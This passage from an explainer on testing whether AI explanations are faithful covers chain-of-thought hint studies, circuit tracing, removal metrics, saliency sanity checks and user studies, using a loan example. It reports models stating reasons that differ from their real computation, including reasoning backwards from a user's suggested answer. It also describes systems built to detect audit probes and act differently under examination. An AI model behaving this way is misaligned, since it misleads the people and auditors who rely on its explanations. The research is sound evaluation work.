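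But reasoning can affect an answer and still be a misleading explanation of it. The branch manager's remark might lead the model to write at length about our applicant's debts and skip her steady job, and this one-sided text might then lead to the refusal. Every sentence about her debts may be true and may have contributed to the refusal. She would still not learn that the model would have approved her without the remark, which is what she most needs to know to contest the decision. A sufficient reason also leaves out most of the inputs, but only ones that could not have changed the outcome.

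Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with more replies as evidence that the reasons are incomplete, not unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its replies would also reach 89% over 16 attempts, and the applicant gets only one letter. The figures also rely on a language model to detect the mentions. When the researchers checked that model's results by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones.

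The objection limits what a low score can prove. A score of 40% means that the stated reasons left out a known influence in 60% of the cases where it seemed to change the answer, not that 60% of the stated reasons were false or had no effect.

### Using the reasons to predict the next answer

If the model's explanation for refusing our applicant is that her debts exceed 40% of her income, we would expect it to refuse a similar applicant with debts of 50%. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers.

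In tests on yes-or-no questions, people used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers, and were right about 80% of the time. Explanations written before the answer were no more helpful than those written afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A bank therefore can't identify its reliable explanation letters by asking customers which ones sound convincing.

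A figure of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with no explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the reader predict each answer twice, without the explanation and then with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, they calculate

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If a loan officer correctly predicts 80 of 100 decisions without the explanations and 86 with them, the explanations have corrected 6 of the 20 errors, a gain of 30%.

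The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by between 11% and 37%.

Part of that gain would come from any sensible explanation. When the explanation came instead from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The other model had no access to how the original had reached its answer, yet its explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth, which appeared in all five families, is the better evidence that a model's explanations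 can contain information about its own workings.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The numbers were still equal, so the principle could not have been its whole reason.

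*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks both people and language models the same kind of question, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own reasons with attribution scores put into words, using predictions made with and without an explanation.

Good predictions don't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones, as the postcode surrogate showed. The bank should therefore include test cases that separate inputs which usually go together, such as a low earner in a rich district.

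### Comparing the stated method with the computation

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can check its explanation more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

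When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

The same method can distinguish chains of thought that reflect how the model reached its answer from those that don't. When the model wrote out steps for finding the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it did use the square root of 64. In another case, it had to calculate the cosine of a large number, and the user suggested an answer. The trace showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. When the researchers varied the suggested answers,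 the cosine reasoning arrived at whatever the user had suggested, while the square root stayed correct.

*Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers make such a trace. They build a replacement model by swapping some of the original model's components for more readable ones trained to imitate them. The new components, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "the sum ends in 5". A graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To test the graph, the researchers suppress some of those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected from the graph.

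These traces are far from complete. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graph also uses the model's attention patterns without explaining how they arose. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trace can give good evidence that a stated method is wrong, especially when suppressing features confirms it, but it can't show that a stated reason was the only cause, because it may miss another.

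Researchers have more recently tried to automate the comparison. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's computation into words, layer by layer, as it writes each part of its reasoning. They then train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translation is itself an explanation of the model, so its faithfulness also needs to be checked.

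All these internal methods require access to the model's components. A bank that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't have that access, but it can still plant hints, change one detail of an application at a time, and compare the new answers with the reasons the model gave.

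## Measuring how true an explanation is to the system

Planting hints or changing applications can show that a language model's stated reasons are false. Surrogates and attributions need other tests. Some of these require only a list of past decisions, so it makes sense to run them before the ones that require access to the network's weights.

### Agreement on the refusals

Suppose a network refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate matches 880 of the 900 approvals and 50 of the 100 refusals, so its fidelity is 93%. This is only three percentage points higher than the 90% a surrogate would score by approving everyone.

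| | Matches on approvals | Matches on refusals | Overall fidelity | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 97.8% | 50% | 93% | 73.9% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

Most people who ask for explanations are among the 100 the network refused. For half of those 100, the surrogate gives only reasons for approval, so the bank can't use it to write their refusal letters. A bank should therefore report fidelity separately for refusals, alongside the score of a surrogate that always gives the most common answer.

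A surrogate can agree closely with a model for different reasons, as the postcode surrogate did. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, found this in practice when they tested ACV, a method that trains a random forest to copy a model and then looks for small sets of inputs that nearly always fix the forest's output. They tuned the forest until it agreed well with the model, but the inputs ACV picked out were often not the ones the model relied on most.

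### Taking an input away

A removal test changes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the output moves. Our applicant scored 0.22 on the loan neuron and needed 0.5. To remove an input, we have to replace its value with another. We could use zero, which has the same effect as leaving the argument out, or the population average, which we will assume is 0.7 for "high debt" and 0.2 for "low income".

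| Input removed | Score with zero in its place | Score with the average in its place |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Low income | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Replacing her inputs with zeros compares her with someone whose debts aren't high at all, so her debts matter most. Replacing them with averages compares her with a typical applicant, and then her income matters most. Her debts are 45% of her income, and the typical degree of 0.7 corresponds to 44%, so swapping her debts for typical ones changes almost nothing. Both rankings are correct, but if an attribution method used one comparison and the checker uses the other, the test can fail a correct explanation.

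*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines how American law handles this choice. Lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Official guidance accepts a comparison with either the average of all applicants or the average of those at or just above the passing score. The paper favours comparing the applicant with an approved applicant close to the passing score, because the refusal notice should tell people where they fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that allows this, although their own illustration uses a much stronger profile.

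Different reference applicants can score exactly at the pass mark, and the explanation can depend on which one we choose. On the loan neuron, someone with debts of 38%, an income of 41 thousand and 3 years in the job scores 0.5, as does someone with debts of 44%, an income of 45 thousand and 3.8 years in the job. Our applicant's debts rank first if we substitute values from the first person, but her income ranks first if we use the second. Averaging over everyone near the pass mark, as the guidance suggests, at least stops the bank from picking the person who gives the answer it prefers.

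### Removing the reasons, or keeping only the reasons

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures of an explanation's faithfulness in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when we remove the inputs the explanation names. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those inputs, so a smaller fall is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can produce opposite scores for the same explanation. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with heavy debts or a short time in their job, and an applicant has both. The explanation "heavy debts" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the debts alone lead to a refusal, but zero on comprehensiveness, because the bank would still refuse the applicant without the debts. If the bank refuses only people with both problems, the scores are reversed.

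Interactions between inputs also affect which reasons an applicant is given. In an example from *Navigating Disagreement*, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure, which uses a form of Shapley values, assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

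Other tests remove the inputs one after another, in the explanation's order of importance, and average the system's scores. One such average is the deletion score. The loan neuron's score for refusal starts at 0.78. Replacing debts, income and time in the job with zeros, in that order, changes it to 0.44, 0.27 and then 0.50, so the average of the four scores is 0.50. Starting with income gives an average of 0.54. The lower average is better because it means the important inputs were removed first. The insertion score is computed by adding the inputs back in the same order.

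*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score and builds explanations that maximise the difference. It acknowledges that such scores are sensitive to their settings, and measures how much they change with the replacement values. Because the explanations are optimised for this test, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked, and a different test is needed to check whether they are faithful.

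### Altered cases that could not exist

If the bank's software removes income by setting it to zero, it creates an impossible applicant, with no income but debts still recorded as 45% of income. The training data included no one like that, so the network's output could be almost anything. The change in the score then reflects both how important income is and how unusual the case is. Blanking out pixels in a photograph causes the same problem.

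*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing ways of altering images often distinguish poorly between valid attribution maps and random ones. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how Poppi and colleagues outscored leading methods on existing measures using Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map. An easy precaution is to score some random explanations alongside the real one. A bank should also limit how many inputs an explanation may name, because one that names every input always has perfect sufficiency.

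*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) outlines the history of several remedies that researchers have tried. ROAR also removes the inputs from the training data and trains a new network, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the new network may work differently from the old one. If we removed income from the data of the bank that uses only income, the retrained network would learn to use postcodes and do just as well, and we would wrongly conclude that income didn't matter to the original.

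ROAD avoids retraining by filling each gap with estimated values. The ROAD paper also reports that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped hole still looks like a bird. The 2026 paper instead generates a new input and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of items at random.

Realistic replacements can fail in the opposite way, by putting back what the test was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives the example of a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. If the snow is removed and a program fills the gap realistically, it will paint in more snow, so the network's answer stays the same and the snow appears not to matter. The paper proposes that a replacement should look familiar to the network but carry no information, so that the network gives every answer about the same score when the input is made entirely of replacement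 values.

For the loan neuron, setting all inputs to zero gives exactly 0.5, which meets the second condition. Using the averages of 0.7 and 0.2, with 0.5 for "long job", gives 0.35, which already leans towards refusal. Averages are therefore a poor stand-in for "no information", though this doesn't make them wrong for a letter that compares the applicant with other people.

Small changes to the inputs keep the case realistic. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), an explanation passes if changing its top-ranked input moves the output more than changing its bottom-ranked input by the same amount. This test is lenient because the inputs ranked in between could be in the wrong order. The paper also compares pairs of models. If two models have different top-ranked inputs, each should react more strongly to its own top-ranked input than the other model does. However, small changes,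 like gradients, miss effects that appear only when an input changes a lot.

### Explaining a model that needs no explanation

With a transparent model, a checker can compare an explanation with how the model actually works. Velmurugan and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, ACV and LINDA-BN this way. LINDA-BN describes a model's behaviour near a case as a network of probabilities. They trained 35 transparent models on 14 public tabular datasets, using decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes models, which combine separate evidence from each input.

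For a tree, the inputs on the path counted as important. For the other models, the important inputs were those with the largest weights, or with the largest difference in likelihood between the two possible answers. Precision is the share of the inputs highlighted by an explanation that are important, and recall is the share of the important inputs that the explanation highlights. The results for the Adult Income census records follow, with precision before the slash and recall after it.

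| Model explained | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN | ACV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.95 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.22 / 0.24 |

No method did well on every kind of model. LIME fits a linear formula, so it did well on logistic regression and badly on naive Bayes, where the inputs have curved effects. LINDA-BN had high recall, but it often gave many inputs similar scores and so highlighted many of them, which tends to raise recall. ACV sometimes found no set of inputs that met its standard and returned nothing, which counted against it.

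Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that users of LIME and SHAP can trust the inputs an explanation highlights but should expect it to leave out others. Their tables support this for decision trees. For other models, the conclusion overstates how far users can trust the highlighted inputs, since LIME's precision was 0.06 on a naive Bayes model of the COMPAS data and SHAP's was 0.08 on a linear model of student results.

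Some of the low scores result from how the study measured faithfulness. It highlighted only inputs whose scores were within the top 5% of the range, which will often be a single input, while a tree's path can contain many. Low recall on trees was therefore almost inevitable. The path is also a questionable standard. Our applicant's path included her time in the job, which made no difference, so an explanation that correctly left it out would score lower.

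SHAP's poor results on linear models have a similar cause. For these models, the study's version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the distance between the applicant's value and the average. With the loan neuron's sum and the averages from the removal test, our applicant's debts would score −2 × 0.05 = −0.10 and her income −1 × 0.55 = −0.55. By the study's standard, debts should come first because their weight is larger. SHAP would put income first, as replacing her values with averages did, because her income is much further from the average. Velmurugan and colleagues recognise this difference, and suggest that SHAP may be more useful to the people who act on a decision than to engineers inspecting a model.

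### Why a pass may not carry over to a network

Velmurugan and colleagues warn that good results on simple models may not carry over to complex ones. Günther and colleagues note that existing proofs also cover only simple models. LIME provably recovers the weights of a linear function, and SHAP recovers those of a linear function or of a sum of separate effects.

In a linear model, each input has the same effect on everyone, so the choice of altered copies hardly matters. In the small loan network, the effect of one input depends on the others, which is why LIME's scores depended on what counted as "near". A bank can make the test more demanding by using a small network whose exact rules it has already worked out, though the network it uses for real decisions will still be larger.

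Another approach is to test explanations on synthetic data, where the researcher decides which inputs determine the outcome. A researcher could invent applicants whose repayments depend only on income, train a network on them, and check whether the explanations name income. Baer and colleagues point out that even a very accurate network may not rely on the intended input. If postcodes reveal income, the network could have learned to use postcodes instead, and an explanation that correctly named them would fail the test.

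Planted answers are still valuable because without them, researchers can compare an explanation only with other explanations. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, says that most existing measures give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others.

Experts' expectations are no substitute for a planted ground truth, because an explanation can be faithful to the system and still look implausible to them. *Evaluating Explainability*, by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a network that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the scan. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background, and a radiologist would find it implausible. The paper's framework nevertheless tests plausibility before faithfulness, and only explanations that pass every earlier stage go on to the medical experts. A hospital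 that followed this order strictly would discard the heatmap that revealed the fault, so faithfulness should be tested first.

### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, in two ways. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised at least 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

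Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

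With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately once the researchers took the scores' signs into account. A person comparing the pictures could easily have missed the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same rapid drop for integrated gradients and reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

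*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper reports tests on pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, using networks trained to recognise just one of them. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these pictures. A method's failure on ordinary photographs is still a reason for suspicion, but it could be partly due to the photographs.

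Passing the weight-randomisation test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A program that generated meaningless scores from the network's weights would pass every time, because its scores would change whenever the weights did. The test is good at detecting explanations that don't depend on the network. For example, if a bank's software always listed the applicant's worst numbers as the reasons for refusal, randomising the weights would leave the list unchanged, and it would fail the test.

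### A system built to pass

All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way under examination as it does in normal use. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a system's owner can break this assumption. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these copies, applies a harmless rule to them, and keeps a discriminatory rule for real applicants. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. Günther and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that many local explanation methods can be manipulated.

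Removal tests that use the same kind of unrealistic copies would support the false explanation. It is better to test the explanation on real applicants. If it gives debts as the reason but the lender really decides by postcode, the lender will have refused some people with light debts in poor districts, and the explanation will match the actual refusals poorly. An auditor can also compare applicants who differ only in postcode. If heavy debts and poor postcodes nearly always go together, both kinds of evidence will be rare, and the auditor may need access to the system itself.

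Velmurugan and colleagues pass on a warning that a provider could choose the explanation method, or its settings, to get a convenient answer, and that an outsider would find this hard to detect. In the loan neuron example, a bank that preferred to blame the applicant's income rather than her debts could do so without altering the system, by comparing her with the population average. Regulators could prevent this by making banks commit to a method and a comparison before they see the cases.

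### How far the measures agree

Measures of faithfulness often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate only weakly, so the best method on one is often the worst on another. The 2025 review that describes Fake-CAM also found different rankings under ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion. In the mammogram experiment in *Evaluating Explainability*, randomising the network's layers disrupted the heatmaps of both methods tested, but covering the highlighted area reduced the network's accuracy for only one of them.

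Measurement error could explain part of this, but *Navigating Disagreement* proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The other, infidelity, checks the sizes of the scores. If $\phi$ is the list of scores, $s(x)$ the system's output for case $x$, and $I$ a random change subtracted from the inputs, it is

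$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Doubling a set of accurate scores would make infidelity worse but leave their order the same, so a deletion test would not notice.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is better than relying on one measure, but they shouldn't be averaged, because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement* proposes choosing the measure according to what the explanation claims. If the bank's letter means that our applicant would have got the loan with smaller debts, the right test is to reduce her debts and see whether the network approves her. If the letter means that her debts alone are a sufficient reason to refuse her, the bank should keep her debts fixed and vary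 everything else. For the loan neuron, the first claim is true if her debts fall far enough, but the second is false, because she would score 0.62 with the same debts, an income of 45 thousand and 5 years in the job.

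## Testing whether people understand the system

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still leave readers misunderstanding the system. Researchers usually test readers' understanding through forward simulation, in which readers predict the system's output.

### How to run the test

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its explanations teach loan officers how its network decides. It could run a test in five steps.

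1. Assign the officers to groups at random. Each group gets a different kind of explanation, and one group gets none.
2. Show each officer 20 past applicants with their explanations. The officer predicts each decision and then sees what the network decided.
3. Show 20 new applicants in the same way, but keep the network's decisions hidden. The officer's score is the share of these 20 that they predict correctly.
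4. Ask the officers to describe in their own words how the network decides. Two people independently compare the answers with the network's actual rule.
5. Ask the officers how well they think they understand the network, and report these ratings separately from the scores.

The test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that an officer who guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50% on average. An officer who guesses can still score well by luck, getting at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time and at least 16 right about 0.6% of the time.

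The explanations must not reveal the answers. If they include attributions with plus and minus signs, an officer may be able to add them up and work out the decision without learning anything about the network. The bank could leave out the signs, or show the explanations only during training and then test what the officers remember.

The written answers matter because a wrong rule can predict well, as the postcode surrogate did.

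### When common sense gives the answer

If a photograph shows a cat and the AI is usually right, people will predict that it will answer "cat" without looking at the explanation. They will then score about the same with a faithful heatmap as with a random one, and researchers may wrongly conclude that faithfulness makes no difference.

Baer and colleagues suspect that this happened in a study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found no relationship between the measured faithfulness of heatmaps and how well people and an AI classified images together. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. Colin and colleagues did ask people to predict an AI's outputs for images, and also found no clear link. Both studies compared existing explanation methods, whose heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity, so neither could isolate the effect of faithfulness.

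Loan decisions have the same problem. Even without an explanation, an experienced officer would expect a bank to refuse our applicant because she has heavy debts and a low income. If experience gives the right answer for 18 of the 20 test cases, a good explanation can add at most two correct answers. The bank therefore needs cases where its system decides differently from what an officer would expect. For the system that refuses everyone who earns less than 35 thousand, a good test case would be someone who earns 34 thousand and has no debts.

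### Moving the heatmap

Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using a task nobody had experience of. They generated random curves of 200 points and added an extra peak or valley spanning 30 points to each. An added peak put the curve in class A, and an added valley put it in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell from the curve alone which one counted. A heatmap marked where the added peak or valley was, but participants had to work out for themselves that its direction decided the class.

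The researchers presented the classes as an AI's decisions, although there was no AI. They changed only the heatmap's position, sliding it sideways so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw one version and completed 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without.

| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
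|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 0.066 lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval running from a drop of 0.148, or almost three correct answers in 20, to a rise of 0.017, so there may be no effect.

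Between 70% and 55% overlap, the researchers ruled out a further drop of 0.10 or more, which they take as a sign of a threshold above 70%. I don't find this convincing, because a steady decline to chance fits the results just as well. The two earlier drops were about equal, at 0.066 and 0.081, and at 70% overlap participants were only 0.044 above chance, so a further drop of 0.10 would have put them below chance.

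Some participants caught on and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, and many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Even 70% overlap was too little for almost everyone, although those heatmaps still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered.

People who predicted well often failed to name the rule. Of the 23 good predictors with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of those 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Other people named the right pattern but predicted poorly. At 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named it got fewer than 16 trials right. Short answers are hard to judge, and the two people who classified them initially disagreed on 27 of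 the 200.

Another 23 participants, across all four groups, wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may never have looked closely at the curve underneath. A more accurate heatmap would probably have made little difference to them, and clearer instructions might have helped more.

The participants' ratings were a poor substitute for the test, because many people whom the explanations had misled still said they understood. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's decisions. Ratings rose with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, where the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

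### What an artificial task can show

The experiment gives good evidence that less faithful explanations can reduce understanding, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and changed only the heatmap's position. It would be hard to show this as clearly with a real network, because nobody would know exactly how faithful each explanation was.

A bank can't use the experiment to predict how its own explanations would perform. Overlap with a known stretch of a curve is a different measure from a removal test, and nobody knows where current methods would fall on this scale. Every group also saw a heatmap, so the results don't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. At 55% overlap, participants may have had too little information, or the heatmap may have drawn their attention to the wrong part of the curve.

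The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a correct explanation described both what the AI used and what really distinguished the classes. When a real network makes decisions for bad reasons, such as postcode, a correct explanation describes what the network used but not what really distinguishes the classes. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, to find out whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

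### Trust follows the system's mistakes

Many studies measure trust instead of understanding. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people to identify offensive tweets and analysed 286 valid responses. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again while seeing a classifier's answers.

The study used three tweet classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Each came with one of three displays: faithful highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, highlights on four random words, or no highlights. To check the highlights, the researchers ran each classifier on only the four highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original answers for at least 97% of tweets with the faithful highlights, and for 72% to 77% with the random ones.

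The participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. Their average scores were as follows.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than the highlights did. Faithfulness made a difference only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones didn't.

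The group without highlights reported the most trust, but its members were the least likely to follow the best classifier into a mistake. When participants had been right and the classifier was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These percentages come from few cases, because the classifier made only about one mistake per set of 15 tweets, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results ambiguous. If the pattern is real, faithful highlights made people more likely to accept the classifier's errors.

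The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so anyone who understood this could have predicted both equally well. But participants rated the worst classifier about 2 for predictability and the best about 3. They seem to have rated how often they agreed with each classifier.

The random highlights were both implausible and unfaithful, so we can't tell which flaw lowered trust. The study didn't test highlights that looked sensible but were unfaithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment suggests that this kind is more dangerous.

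### More confidence without better decisions

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values against no explanation. Each version replaced missing inputs differently. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including German credit records and real card payments.

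For each case, the reviewer saw a model's risk score, usually alongside a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values. The reviewer then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

None of the eight versions clearly changed how often the reviewers were right. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. These estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit is still possible. For the version with the highest estimate, the 95% interval calculated from the reported error is about 0.8 to 1.7.

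Reviewers did become more confident. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49%, 55% and 58%. If a reviewer felt strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, a 58% increase in the odds would raise that to about 51%. The other five versions had smaller effects, one of them only 2%, although the paper describes the increase as consistent.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Their results justify looking for this bias but don't establish it, because accuracy did not clearly fall and the reviewers may have been too hesitant to begin with. A direct test would check whether explanations make people follow the model's mistakes more often.

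The study also suggests that automatic scores may be a poor way to choose explanations. The version with the best insertion score also concentrated its attributions on the fewest inputs, yet it was one of three that reviewers found especially confusing.

Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but they have released the review data for others to check. The reviewers never had to predict the model's output, so we don't know whether any of the explanations helped them understand the model.

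### Conclusions that do not follow

Suppose the bank uses the loan neuron and correctly tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of 32.5% of her income. She might conclude that her income made no difference, but it also counted against her.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested how often people make this kind of mistake. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of models that predicted disease risk. The models were decision trees and logistic regressions, so the researchers could make every explanation completely faithful.

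Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different disease and patient, and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation contained enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other. For example, a ranking of inputs by importance can show that a model relies most on glucose, but not that higher insulin would raise the predicted risk.

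| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two inputs vary | 85% |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". Their best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, while random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

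People who wrongly gave a definite answer were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference was statistically significant for the ranking and for the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are more likely to mislead. People found counterfactuals harder to understand but over-interpreted them less, which fits this pattern. The model itself fits less well, because it was the hardest to understand, yet participants were not clearly better at recognising its limits than the limits of the ranking or the map. The study compared only four explanations, with one pair of statements for each, so the wording of particular statements could also have affected the order.

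### Correcting the reader by conversation

Giving people more explanations doesn't necessarily correct a misreading. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) first reports interviews with nine people who saw three explanations of the same decision side by side. Some used one explanation to confirm a wrong conclusion they had drawn from another. A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never pointed out the original mistake.

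The researchers then built a chatbot that handles questions the current explanation can't answer. It first tells the user why that explanation can't answer the question, and then shows one that can.

The study tested the chatbot with 316 people, using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Half saw Shapley values, and the others saw curves of how the score changes as one input varies. Within each half, one group had no chatbot, one had a version that only explained the limits, and one had the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

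The researchers then removed the chatbot and tested everyone on two new applicants. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those questions that each group answered correctly.

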